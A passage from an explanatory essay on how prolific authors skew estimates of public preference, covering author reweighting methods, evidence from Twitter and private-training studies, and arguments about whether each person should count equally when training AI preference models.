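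The 65% for option A is therefore an accurate answer to some questions. A moderator should use it to estimate how many pro-A posts will need reading next month. But it is a biased estimate of the share of people who favour A, which is how people would naturally read a learned preference. Neither average includes people who wrote nothing, and *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* makes the same point about clusters with no observed members.

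### Meng's analysis of large, unrepresentative samples

The identity also works if some people's nᵢ is 0. Suppose that nᵢ is 1 for everyone in a data set and 0 for everyone else in the population, and that f is the fraction of the population in the data. The CV of n is then √((1 − f) ÷ f), and the identity becomes the formula at the centre of Meng's paper:

- sample mean − population mean = r × SD(y) × √((1 − f) ÷ f)

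Here r is the correlation between being in the data and holding the view in question, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*. In a proper random sample it is close to zero, and it gets closer as the population grows. When people choose whether to take part, it doesn't necessarily shrink in this way.

Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. He guessed that all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign together covered up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large academic survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a pollster. Under the formula, that correlation would make the polls understate Trump's support by 0.005 × 0.5 × √99, or about 2.5 points. A random sample of about 400 people would have a typical error of the same size. Someone who treated the 2.3 million people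 as a random sample would claim a margin of error of 0.06 points, when about 5 points would be realistic. Meng calls this tendency of larger datasets to make people more confident in wrong estimates the Big Data Paradox.

The figure of 400 is an illustration, since it depends on a rough guess about the number of people polled and assumes that nobody lied or changed their mind. But a later election supports the general pattern. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) compared a large 2024 survey with the election results in each state. The errors for Trump were within the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded 10 standard deviations in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas. The errors for Kamala Harris followed the pattern less strongly.

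Meng's effective sample size includes bias and Kish's doesn't, a distinction that *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) also makes. For the fictional site, Kish's formula gives 155 effective authors. Dividing the variance of people's views by the square of the error gives a figure that reflects the bias, about 8 (0.249 ÷ 0.175²). Counting the 4,500 posts therefore measures what the 1,000 people think about as accurately as asking eight of them at random. With the Pew-sized gap, it is about as accurate as asking 184.

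A biased source can still be useful for tracking changes over time. *Big data, big problems* argues that the data defect correlation is little help in judging a survey used for this purpose. If support for A rises by 5 points in both groups, its share of the people goes from 47.5% to 52.5% and its share of the posts from 65% to 70%. The posts overstate the level of support but show the correct change. This works only if the same kinds of people keep posting at the same relative rates, and Törnberg's figures for X between 2020 and 2024 show how badly that assumption can fail.

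Nobody can calculate the data defect correlation from a data set alone, because the data contain no information about the missing people's views. Meng had to wait for the election results to calculate it, and researchers who use the formula for other surveys also need an outside source for the true figure. They can measure the difference between the 65% and the 47.5% without an outside source if they have the authors' names.

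## Reweighting by author: methods and test results

On the fictional site with 1,000 people, 65% of the posts favour option A but only 47.5% of the people do. An analyst who knows who wrote each post can remove some or all of this 17.5-point gap by changing how much each post counts.

### Weights, caps and resampling

The most direct method gives each post a weight of 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of posts by its author. Each post by someone who wrote 36 counts as 1/36, and a post by someone who wrote only one counts in full. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains that these weights are used because they add up to 1 within each cluster, so every cluster counts equally. Here the posts for A have a total weight of 475 out of 1,000, or 47.5%.

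Developers can do the same in training by multiplying the loss on each post by 1/nᵢ. On the tram forum, the loss would then be lowest when the model gives "trams" a probability of 46%, the author-weighted share, instead of 64%. For a preference model, nᵢ would be the number of comparisons a voter supplied.

In resampling, the analyst picks one post at random from each author, calculates A's share of those 1,000 posts, and repeats this many times with new picks. The average settles at the author-weighted share. Seaman and colleagues credit this approach to Hoffman and colleagues and note that 1/n weights give equivalent results in large samples with less computing. Resampling is still useful because no author appears twice in a draw, so software that treats all observations as independent gives the right margin of error for that draw.

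A *contribution cap* keeps at most K posts per author, picked at random, and counts them equally. *Tempering* keeps every post but weights each one by nᵢ^(t − 1), where nᵢ is the author's number of posts, so the author's total weight is nᵢ^t. Setting t to 1 gives volume weighting, and setting it to 0 gives author weighting. When t is 0.5, the total weight is the square root of nᵢ, so someone with 36 posts counts six times as much as someone with one.

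| Method | Total weight of an author with 36 posts | Estimated support for A | Effective number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting (t = 1) | 36 | 65.0% | 155 |
| Square-root tempering (t = 0.5) | 6 | 55.0% | 500 |
| Cap of 5 posts | 5 | 53.9% | 576 |
| Cap of 2 posts | 2 | 49.5% | 931 |
| Author weighting (t = 0) | 1 | 47.5% | 1,000 |

A cap of 5 removes nearly two thirds of the bias, but A still wins. B wins only if a prolific poster counts for less than 2.25 times as much as other posters. A mild correction can easily leave the wrong option ahead when the question is close.

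Caps work better than tempering when a few people post enormous amounts. Suppose 10 people write 396 posts each, instead of 100 people writing 36 each, and the two groups' views stay the same. The true per-person share is 45.3%. Square-root tempering counts each of the ten as about 20 people and gives 49.2%, while a cap of 5 posts per person gives 46.2%.

Some analysts drop prolific posters. In the original example, this would leave the 900 others, 45% of whom favour A, so the estimate would be 2.5 points too low. That is a much smaller error than 17.5 points, but it comes from ignoring a tenth of the people. Dropping accounts makes more sense when they belong to bots or companies, whose preferences the analyst doesn't want to measure.

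All these methods also depend on which posts nᵢ covers. Suppose Ann has written 100 posts, one of them about trams, and Ben's only post is about trams. If nᵢ covers the whole site, Ben's opinion on trams counts 100 times as much as Ann's. If it covers only posts about trams, their opinions count equally. Phoaks avoided the problem by counting recommenders separately for each web page. *CRT-Estimands Framework* mentions another option, giving equal weight to each month within a cluster. On a forum, someone who posted 50 times in one month would count once, and someone who posted every month for a year would count twelve times.

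### What author weighting costs in precision

A second post by the same person usually adds less information than the first, but it may still add some. Let ρ be the correlation between two posts by the same author. It is 1 if people always take the same side, and 0 if one person's posts are no more alike than posts by strangers. If a single post has variance σ², the average of an author's n posts has this variance:

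- variance of an author's average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

If how much people post is unrelated to their views, each author's average is an unbiased estimate of the same overall figure. The most precise way to combine the averages is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance:

- most precise author weight = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes* (Guittet, Ravaud and Giraudeau, 2006) uses these weights to calculate how many patients a trial needs. When ρ is 0, the weight is n, which is volume weighting, and when ρ is 1, the weight is always 1, which is author weighting. For values in between, the weight levels off at 1/ρ as n grows. If ρ is 0.1, for example, someone with 36 posts gets a weight of 8, someone with 1,000 posts gets 9.9, and nobody gets more than 10. Capping each author at K posts therefore roughly approximates the most precise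 weights for a ρ of about 1/K.

The next table applies this to the fictional site's 4,500 posts. Its last three columns give the number of posts, each by a different person, that would produce an equally precise estimate.

| Correlation between an author's posts (ρ) | Most precise weight for an author with 36 posts | Volume weighting | Author weighting | Most precise weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
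| 0 | 36 | 4,500 | 1,108 | 4,500 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 1,184 | 1,096 | 1,700 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 300 | 1,051 | 1,095 |
| 1 | 1 | 155 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On this site, author weighting is more precise than volume weighting whenever ρ is above about 0.11. Posts about whether to build a tram line probably have a much higher ρ, since few people change sides from week to week. One person's ratings of 36 restaurants could well have a lower ρ.

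When ρ is 0, the precision of author weighting relative to volume weighting is 1 ÷ (mean(n) × mean(1/n)). In an example from Seaman and colleagues, half the clusters have one member and half have four. The relative precision is then 1 ÷ (2.5 × 0.625), or 0.64, so author weighting in effect wastes about a third of the data. On the fictional site, it would waste three quarters.

Guittet and colleagues considered trials in which 20% of the clusters contain 80% of the patients. With 40 clusters in each arm and a ρ of 0.005, a trial planned with equal cluster weights needed 861 patients per arm to detect a small effect, compared with 286 under the most precise weights. With a ρ of 0.10, the figures were 2,116 and 1,881, a relatively small difference.

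The weights that give the most precise average are risky if prolific posters hold different views from other posters. *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* warns that weighting by inverse variance can bias an average when the size of each person's effect is correlated with its variance. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* allows more efficient methods like these only if there is strong prior reason to believe that cluster size is unrelated to the outcome.

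Suppose that ρ is 0.1 on the fictional site, and that 70% of prolific posters' posts and 45% of other people's favour A. Switching from author weighting to the most precise weights would reduce the margin of error from 3.0 points to 2.4, but it would also raise the estimate from 47.5% to 56.8%, a shift that far outweighs the gain in precision.

An analyst can test whether the volume-weighted and author-weighted averages differ, a method that Seaman and colleagues attribute to Benhin and colleagues. With 1,000 people who post as they do on the fictional site, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 7 points. The 17.5-point gap would exceed that range, but the 3.5-point gap based on Pew's figures would not. A non-significant result is therefore not a good reason to go back to volume weighting.

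### A test on 1.5 billion tweets

Giorgi, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2018) tested author weighting on a very large scale in *The Remarkable Benefit of User-Level Aggregation for Lexical-based Population-Level Predictions*. They tried to predict statistics about American counties from the words people there used on Twitter, and compared several ways of adding up those words.

The researchers started with 37.6 billion tweets from July 2009 to February 2015. For most of that period, the tweets were a random tenth of everything on Twitter. The researchers used coordinates or the location in a user's profile to place tweets in counties, and kept only tweets in English. For the main comparison, they also required at least 30 tweets from each user, which left 1.53 billion tweets by 5.25 million users.

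The researchers described each county by how often people there used each of 10,000 words and 2,000 topics, which are groups of related words. They calculated these frequencies in three ways:

- per tweet, by dividing the number of times a word appeared by the county's number of tweets
- pooled, by treating the county's tweets as one long text and calculating each word's share of it
- by user, by calculating each word's share of each user's text and then averaging over users

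Only the last of these is author weighting. For each version, the researchers trained a regression model on nine tenths of the counties to predict the statistics, then tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested every county. Income and education came from the census, life satisfaction from surveys with a five-point scale, and heart disease death rates from official health records. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual figures.

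| How the words were combined | Income | Education | Life satisfaction | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per tweet | .68 | .80 | .26 | .70 |
| Pooled | .73 | .80 | .37 | .70 |
| By user | .82 | .88 | .47 | .75 |

Author weighting did best on all four. The share of the variation between counties that the predictions explain (the squared correlation) rose from 53% to 67% for income and from 14% to 22% for life satisfaction. These are big improvements for a change that requires no new data and very little extra calculation.

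Giorgi and colleagues suspected that a small number of "super users", such as organisations and bots, were distorting the pooled data, so they dropped every account above a certain number of tweets and reran the predictions. This time the pooled data also included users with fewer than 30 tweets.

| Method | Accounts dropped | Income | Education | Life satisfaction | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
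| Pooled | None | .73 | .82 | .31 | .72 |
| Pooled | Over 1,000 tweets | .81 | .87 | .41 | .75 |
| Pooled | Over 500 tweets | .81 | .87 | .44 | .75 |
| Pooled | Over 50 tweets | .73 | .84 | .34 | .68 |
| By user | None | .81 | .87 | .48 | .76 |
| By user | Over 500 tweets | .80 | .87 | .47 | .76 |
| By user | Over 50 tweets | .68 | .80 | .34 | .64 |

The unrestricted author-weighted results differ by .01 from those in the main comparison, so differences of that size probably mean nothing.

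Dropping the 612,000 accounts with over 500 tweets gave the pooled data most of the benefit of author weighting. It didn't improve the author-weighted predictions, presumably because those accounts no longer dominated any county. Dropping accounts with over 50 tweets removed 4.7 million people and made the author-weighted predictions worse on every measure. The pooled data lost most of the gain from the higher threshold, and its heart disease predictions were worse than with no threshold. Prolific users evidently supply useful information as long as their tweets don't dominate the data. Giorgi and colleagues didn't try contribution caps or tempering, which would have kept these users at a reduced weight.

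Author weighting did less well with fewer tweets. The researchers repeated the main comparison with a 1% sample of Twitter, which is all that most researchers can get. In the roughly 950 counties that still had enough users, author weighting did better than pooling when both used the same people's tweets. But pooling everyone's tweets, including those of users with fewer than 30, did better on education (.83 against .79) and heart disease (.68 against .66). When the test covered all the original counties, pooling everyone's tweets also did clearly better on life satisfaction (.34 against .28).

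The likely reason is the 30-tweet minimum, which excludes many more people from a smaller sample. Reducing the influence of prolific users helps, but so does including more users, and the researchers couldn't do both in the smaller sample.

The minimum matters in the larger sample too, because it meant that author weighting gave equal weight only to fairly active users. The sample contained about a tenth of all tweets, so people needed to have posted roughly 300 times in five and a half years to qualify. Pew found that the median American user tweeted twice a month in 2018. At that rate, reaching 300 tweets would take over twelve years.

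The results are also weak evidence about preferences. A model can predict a county's income from words that express no opinion, and none of the four targets was a preference. Life satisfaction comes closest, but being content with your life is different from wanting something. A correlation is also unaffected by bias that is the same everywhere. If prolific posters raised every county's predicted support for trams by 10 points, the correlation between predicted and actual support would not change. Most of the improvement could therefore come from less noise. The experiment is a good reason to expect author weighting to help, but it can't show how much bias the weighting removes from an estimate of what people want.

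### Author weights inside a language model

Author weighting is harder to apply to a language model than to a tally, because the model's answer depends on the prompt. The table shows how a model with the lowest possible loss would answer the three earlier tram forum prompts if developers weighted each post by 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of posts by its author across the whole forum.

| Text before the question of trams or buses | Probability of "trams" under volume weighting | Under author weighting |
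|---|---|---|
| Nothing that identifies the author | 64% | 46% |
| "Headway" | 69% | 61% |
| "Hello all, this is my first post" | 46% | 40% |

Author weighting works as intended when the prompt contains no clue about the author. It is less effective for the prompt with "headway", because the busiest members wrote 400 of the 410 posts that contain the word. Each of those 400 posts has a weight of 1/80 and each of the other ten has a weight of 1/5, so the busiest members still have five sevenths of the total weight.

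Everyone posted the greeting once, so the unweighted answer was already right, and author weighting distorts it. The weights count a busy member's greeting as 1/80 and anyone else's as 1/5, so the busiest members barely affect the result. In principle, developers could calculate separate weights for each context, but language has no fixed list of contexts.

Author weighting also changes how often the model trains on each text. If training still used 4,500 posts in each pass through the fictional site's data, the model would train on each occasional poster's only post 4.5 times per pass on average, and on each post by a prolific poster about once every eight passes. *XDoGE* (2025) uses this kind of sampling, but reweights languages rather than authors. It repeats text in languages whose weight is higher than their share of the data, and undersamples text in languages whose weight is lower.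 Repetition may be riskier with individuals, because a model that trains on someone's only post many times is more likely to memorise it.

### Limits per person in private and federated training

Privacy researchers already limit how much each person contributes to a model, though for a different reason. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that a model would come out almost the same if one unit of data were missing. Developers usually treat a single text as the unit, which gives someone who wrote thousands of texts much weaker protection than someone who wrote one. User-level differential privacy addresses this by treating everything a person wrote as one unit.

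Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested two ways of providing this guarantee. They used a small version of GPT-2 and emails from Enron, a defunct American energy company. The median number of emails per sender in the training data was 2 and the average was 13.2, but one sender had sent 5,049.

One method, *group privacy*, takes k emails from each sender before training and adds enough random noise to hide the influence of any k emails. Chua and colleagues also repeated the emails of people who had sent fewer than k until they had k. Every sender therefore supplied the same number of emails, so the method weighted by author as well as capping contributions.

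The other method, *user-wise DP-SGD*, works during training. At each step it does the following:

1. Pick a batch of senders at random.
2. Sample k emails from each one.
3. Work out how each email would change the model, and average these changes for each sender.
4. Shrink any sender's average change that exceeds a fixed size.
5. Average over the senders, add noise and update the model.

The person who sent 5,049 emails has the same chance of being in a batch as someone who sent one. Shrinking large changes sets the same upper limit on each person's influence over the update, but doesn't make their influence equal. A sender whose writing is very unusual would probably cause a large change to the model, so this step may weaken uncommon views more than common ones.

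Chua and colleagues measured the results by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts new text (lower is better). With no noise, raising k from 2 to 10 lowered perplexity from 23.0 to 19.5 for group privacy and from 22.9 to 18.6 for user-wise DP-SGD. A larger k gives the model more varied text from each sender, while every sender still counts equally. With strong privacy protection, group privacy did best at a k of 5, because a larger k also requires more noise. User-wise DP-SGD usually did slightly better than group privacy at the same level of protection. The researchers suspect that repeating emails may have hurt the group-privacy models.

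These comparisons are between different values of k, so they don't show how much limiting contributions hurts performance compared with ordinary training on every email. Perplexity also doesn't measure opinions. Which k texts are kept could matter more for preferences than for privacy. For group privacy, keeping each sender's longest emails gave the best perplexity on the Enron data. But on a forum, people's longest posts may well be their angriest, in which case a random choice would represent their views better.

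Chua and colleagues also used a collection of book summaries that doesn't include authors' names, so they had to treat each book as a separate author. Author weighting would have the same problem with much of the text on the web.

*Federated learning* trains a model without collecting everyone's text in one place. A server sends the current model to people's phones, each phone trains it on its owner's text, and the server averages the updates. McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging in 2017 and weighted each update by the number of examples on the phone. This is volume weighting, so a phone with 36 posts would count 36 times as much as a phone with one.

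Giving every phone the same weight is close to author weighting, but a phone with more text may still have more influence because it takes more training steps before sending its update. Shrinking large updates limits this extra influence. Chua and colleagues point out that user-wise DP-SGD resembles a private version of federated averaging. In user-wise DP-SGD, however, the developer has all the text and can choose which of each person's texts to use.

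### Weights for topics and comparisons

Much of the work on reweighting a language model's training data concerns factors other than authorship. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, discusses imbalances between subject areas, languages and types of task. Wu also warns that web text over-represents majority perspectives. Participation inequality can have the opposite effect, because most posts may express a view that most people reject.

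*ToReMi* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reweighted text by topic while training a small GPT-2 model on 2.6 billion tokens. Every 100 steps, it compared the model's average loss on each topic with the average over all topics. For the first 4,000 steps, it gave topics that the model predicted badly extra weight, up to five times the normal amount. After that, it reduced the weight of such topics to as little as a tenth, on the theory that text which remains hard to predict is often noise. One version did 5.78% better than ordinary training on a grammar test, but ordinary training did better on some other tests, such as judging how similar two sentences are.

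Topic weights can't correct an imbalance between authors who write about the same topic. If every post about trams and buses counts five times as much, the tram forum still favours trams by 64% to 36%. A higher weight also gives prolific authors more influence over the whole model if they wrote most of the text on that topic.

Some methods weight individual comparisons. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts a technique that trains a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It assigns each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the recorded choice, then:

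- probability of the recorded choice = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

A comparison with a w of 1 counts as usual, one with a w of 0.5 has no effect, and one with a w of 0 counts as a vote for the other option. The method assumes that most comparisons are reliable and identifies a minority that doesn't fit. This is sensible if that minority consists of careless clicks, but if a few prolific voters supplied most of the comparisons, the method could treat everyone else's honest choices as errors. On the fictional site, the 35% of posts that favour B come from 52.5% of the people, so discounting those posts would increase the bias.

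Driss and colleagues ignored who voted when they learned their weights, but their small set of trusted examples might make up for this. If developers asked a representative group of people for one comparison each and used those as the trusted set, the learned weights might move the model towards what a typical person prefers, even if the rest of the data were anonymous. Weights learned on a small model also transfer to much larger ones, so testing this could take fairly little compute. It would work only if the text of a comparison gives some clue to whose taste it reflects.

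### Does author weighting change a model's opinions?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested how author weighting affects the opinions that a language model or preference model expresses. Giorgi and colleagues predicted county statistics, and Chua and colleagues measured how well models predicted emails.

Choosing whose answers to count can change what a data set seems to show. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two sets of human ratings collected to help align AI systems. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. However, the researchers selected raters by consistency rather than by how many ratings they had given, and these figures describe the ratings, not the opinions of a model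 trained on them.

A good test would train two models on the same forum's posts, one with volume weighting and one with author weighting, and compare their answers with a survey of the people who wrote the posts. A third model would use the same author weights, shuffled randomly among authors. It is needed to tell whether the author-weighted model's answers differed because occasional posters had more influence, or just because training repeated some posts many times and hardly used others.

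## Whether every author should count equally

Author weighting reduces the influence of the people who wrote the most, and some of them might deserve their greater influence. They may care more about the matter, know more about it, or have more to lose.

If the system's builders want to know what a population prefers, that goal is reason enough to count each person once, without any theory of fairness. On the fictional site, 47.5% of the 1,000 people prefer option A, and that percentage counts someone who wrote 36 posts only once.

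Fairness matters when the builders choose the question, especially if the answer will decide something like whether a town gets a tram or how a chatbot treats its users. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* notes that political theorists widely regard giving each person's opinion equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, quoted in *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism*, writes that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say".

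Social choice theory studies how groups can combine individual votes or preferences into a decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind in the right direction.

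Treating voters alike, or *anonymity*, means the result stays the same if two people swap votes. Volume weighting fails this test. If a prolific poster who favours A swapped opinions with an occasional poster who favours B, each side would have the same number of supporters as before, but A would lose 35 posts. However, May's theorem assumes anonymity without justifying it, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks prolific posters have earned their extra weight.

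People who post more may not care more, because output depends on free time, habit and motive as well as conviction. The people in Srinivasan's study who posted more after going viral presumably didn't start caring more about everything they wrote about, but weighting by volume would have given all their opinions more influence.

### Does posting more mean caring more?

Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, object that one person, one vote gives no extra weight to people with stronger interests, which can lead to a tyranny of the majority. Suppose 60 people in a town slightly prefer buses and 40 badly need a tram. With equal votes, the town gets buses. If the 40 post more because they need the tram more, weighting people by how much they post might produce the better decision.

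This is a serious objection, because author weighting throws away information about how much people care. But the number of posts is a bad measure of that. Suppose each post is worth b units of effort to its author, and the nth post takes c × n units because writing gets more tiresome. People stop after about b ÷ c posts. A nurse with a b of 10 and a c of 5 writes two posts, while a retired man with a b of 4 and a c of 0.1 writes 40. The nurse cares two and a half times as much but posts a twentieth as often, and nobody can work out b from the number of posts without knowing c.

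The example also assumes that a b of 10 means the same thing for different people. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, denied this, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen replied that someone ranking policies by how good they are for society may need to compare people's welfare, even if a voting method doesn't need to. Sen seems right that a council can judge that a tram matters more to someone who can't drive than to someone with two cars. But the council would base that judgement on facts about their lives, which a post count doesn't supply.

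Quadratic voting, the remedy that Posner and Weyl defend, charges v² for v votes. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care. Square-root tempering uses the same arithmetic, since an author needs 36 posts to get a weight of 6. It would work like quadratic voting if every author gave up the same amount to write a post, but the retired man gives up far less to write 36 posts than the nurse would. Paying with money creates a milder version of this problem, because a rich person can pay the same price more easily.

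Any rule that rewards apparent intensity also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with three people who rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Two think it deserves a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so honest ratings would average 5. The third person can lower the average to 4, closer to the 3 they want, by rating the answer 0. The median would be 6 either way. On a forum that counts posts, people can exaggerate just by posting again.

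Builders who want to know how much people care can collect better evidence. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that with one comparison per person, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split evenly between two passionate camps, because each option wins half the time in both. Two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. Neither method requires giving more weight to someone who makes a thousand comparisons.

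### Expertise on questions of fact

Prolific posters may also know more than other people. That is a good reason to weight authors unequally when a question has a correct answer, but the weights should depend on how often people are right rather than how often they post.

Even on questions of fact, there is a case for equal votes. Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that if everyone has the same chance of being right, that chance is better than a coin toss, and people judge independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one person. Its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If some people are more reliable than others, however, a weighted vote can do better. With two equally likely answers, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is:

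- weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

A vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds on the chosen answer by p ÷ (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the vote's weight is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One vote from the first person should therefore outweigh five opposing votes from people who are right 60% of the time, but not six.

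Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might have reasons to depart from anonymity (treating all evaluators equally), for instance because some evaluators are more experienced or have been influenced by others. The second reason often counts against prolific posters, because ten posts in which one person repeats a claim are not ten independent judgements. Weighting by volume can therefore go wrong even when the prolific poster is an expert. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper also found no strong link between quantity and quality, so output is not a good stand-in for accuracy.

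On questions of taste and value, knowing more doesn't entitle anyone to more weight. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. They argue that technical experts may know best how to reach a goal, but that this gives them no right to represent other people's interests. Experts can still have influence through the votes of people who find their reasons convincing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow that better-informed people might have more votes when everyone has the same interests and people differ only in knowledge.

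They also accept that some people are better at recognising what is good for themselves and others. But above a basic threshold of competence, they see no publicly acceptable way to rank people by this ability, so everyone should count equally. How much someone posts about ethics on a forum is an even less plausible basis for ranking them.

### One programming forum, two questions

Suppose a developer uses votes on a programming forum to teach a chatbot which answers are correct and what tone readers like. Suppose also that five people judge each technical question independently, and that one is right 90% of the time while the other four are each right 60% of the time.

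For the question about tone, 1,000 people choose between terse and friendly replies. Fifty of them are experts, who are also the busiest users and cast 90% of the votes. Eighty percent of the experts prefer terse replies, compared with 30% of everyone else.

| How the developer weights votes | Chance of picking the correct answer | Apparent support for terse replies |
|---|---|---|
| Each person equally | 79% | 32.5% |
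| By each person's accuracy | 90% | 41% |
| By number of votes cast | 90% if the busiest of the five is the expert, 60% if not | 75% |

Weighting by accuracy is best for the technical question. The expert always decides with these numbers, because the other four have a combined weight of only 1.62. For the question about tone, 32.5% is the right figure, and giving experts extra weight makes the estimate less accurate. Weighting by the number of votes would make the chatbot terse with a public that mostly prefers friendliness. That weighting gets the technical question right 90% of the time only if the most active of the five is the expert.

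People may upvote an answer because it is correct, because its tone is pleasant, or both, so the developer has to separate correctness from tone before weighting the votes differently. One way is to learn about tone only from pairs of answers that are both correct. Conitzer and colleagues mention training methods that rate attributes such as helpfulness and humour separately, which would let the developer weight votes differently for each attribute. For some technical questions, the developer may not need votes at all, because running the code shows whether it works.

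Some questions involve both taste and fact. How readable code is depends partly on taste, but it also affects how quickly other programmers find mistakes in it. A developer could measure how quickly they find them and give every author an equal vote on the matters of taste.

### People with more at stake

Prolific posters are sometimes the people whom a decision affects most. In a hypothetical forum for 1,000 people with migraine, 100 have attacks almost every day. A clinic is deciding whether to spend its money on a new preventive drug or on quicker appointments. Among those with daily attacks, 80% prefer the drug, compared with 40% of the others. If everyone counts equally, support for the drug is 44%. If the people with daily attacks write 60% of the posts, counting posts raises that figure to 64%, and the clinic might reasonably consider this result fairer.

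Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, meaning how much the choice affects their interests. On this view, equal votes are fair only when stakes are roughly equal, as they take them to be in general elections, and feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to earn extra weight. If votes are weighted by stakes, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the winner is the option whose supporters gain more in total than its opponents lose.

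Suppose the clinic's decision matters five times as much to people with daily attacks. Giving them five votes each produces 760 votes for the drug and 640 for quicker appointments. If it matters twice as much, the drug loses with 520 votes to 580. The result depends on a ratio that the clinic would have to state and defend. Counting posts gives each person with daily attacks 13.5 times the influence of each of the others, a ratio that nobody chose or has reason to think is right.

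Weighting people by how much they write also distributes influence poorly among those with daily attacks. The most severely affected may be too ill to write, while someone who has found a good treatment may have plenty of energy to do so.

A simpler solution is to narrow the target population. If the clinic wants to know what people with daily attacks prefer, it can say so, count each of those 100 people once, and report that 80% want the drug. This is better than letting their posts dominate a figure meant to describe everyone on the forum. But it gives the other 900 people no weight, so it suits only questions in which they have little at stake. If money spent on the drug would otherwise pay for their appointments, the clinic needs to count everyone equally or state the weights it uses.

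Author weighting may already reflect stakes to some extent. Brighouse and Fleurbaey observe that a 40% minority with a lot at stake can win an ordinary vote if enough of the less concerned majority don't vote. Similarly, people whom an issue hardly affects may not post about it. Weighting those who do post by how much they write could then count stakes twice.

*The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, discusses an alternative proposed by Goodin and Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and decides how to spread it over the decisions that affect them. Weighting each post by its author's output across the whole site has a similar effect, which is why Ann's post about trams counted for so much less than Ben's. But Ann never agreed to divide her influence that way, and she may not have known that her posts on other subjects would reduce her say about trams.

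Philosophers like Kolodny worry about unequal weights because a society in which some people's votes count for more may not be a society of equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that giving more weight to people with more at stake need not have this effect. This argument is easier to accept when different people get the extra weight on different questions. Prolific posters keep their advantage much longer, since the top group consists of mostly the same people from year to year.

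### Choosing the weights when training AI

Developers who train a preference model on pooled votes choose how much weight each voter gets, even if they think of the task as pure statistics. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes such training as an implicit social choice rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard methods treat evaluators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

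Conitzer and colleagues propose a way to keep people from counting more because they supply more data. Developers would first train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. They would then list sets of characteristics that together represent everyone the system affects, predict a rating for each set, and combine the ratings under an openly chosen rule. Someone who supplied 5,000 ratings would help make the predictions accurate but wouldn't get 5,000 votes. This would keep what is useful in prolific users' data, which still improved Giorgi and colleagues' predictions once it no longer dominated.

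The prediction step is the weak point. If nearly all the ratings from young nurses come from three very active ones, the model will probably predict similar ratings for other young nurses. The final weights would look equal even though the predicted opinions of thousands of people were based mostly on those three.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, include an explicit weight for each person. If uᵢ(y) is how much person i values answer y, and wᵢ is that person's weight, the model should favour answers with a high total:

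- value of answer y to the group = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ(y)

Giving everyone the same weight wᵢ doesn't give them the same influence, because people with larger values of uᵢ still move the total more. If developers estimate these values with the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in value between two replies is 2.9 for someone who picks the friendly one 95% of the time and 0.4 for someone who picks it 60% of the time. The first person therefore counts about seven times as much. That person may have a stronger preference, or the second person may click carelessly.

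Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse rules that record only which of two answers each person prefers on each question the model will be asked. They prove that under such rules nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. If each person had one equal vote per question, posting more or sounding more certain would not increase anyone's influence. The drawback is that someone with a mild preference for friendly replies would count as much as someone who can't bear terse ones.

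## When accounts and people do not match

Author weighting requires each post to be labeled with its author. At best the label is an account name, and a site can have more or fewer accounts than people who post.

### Text without author names

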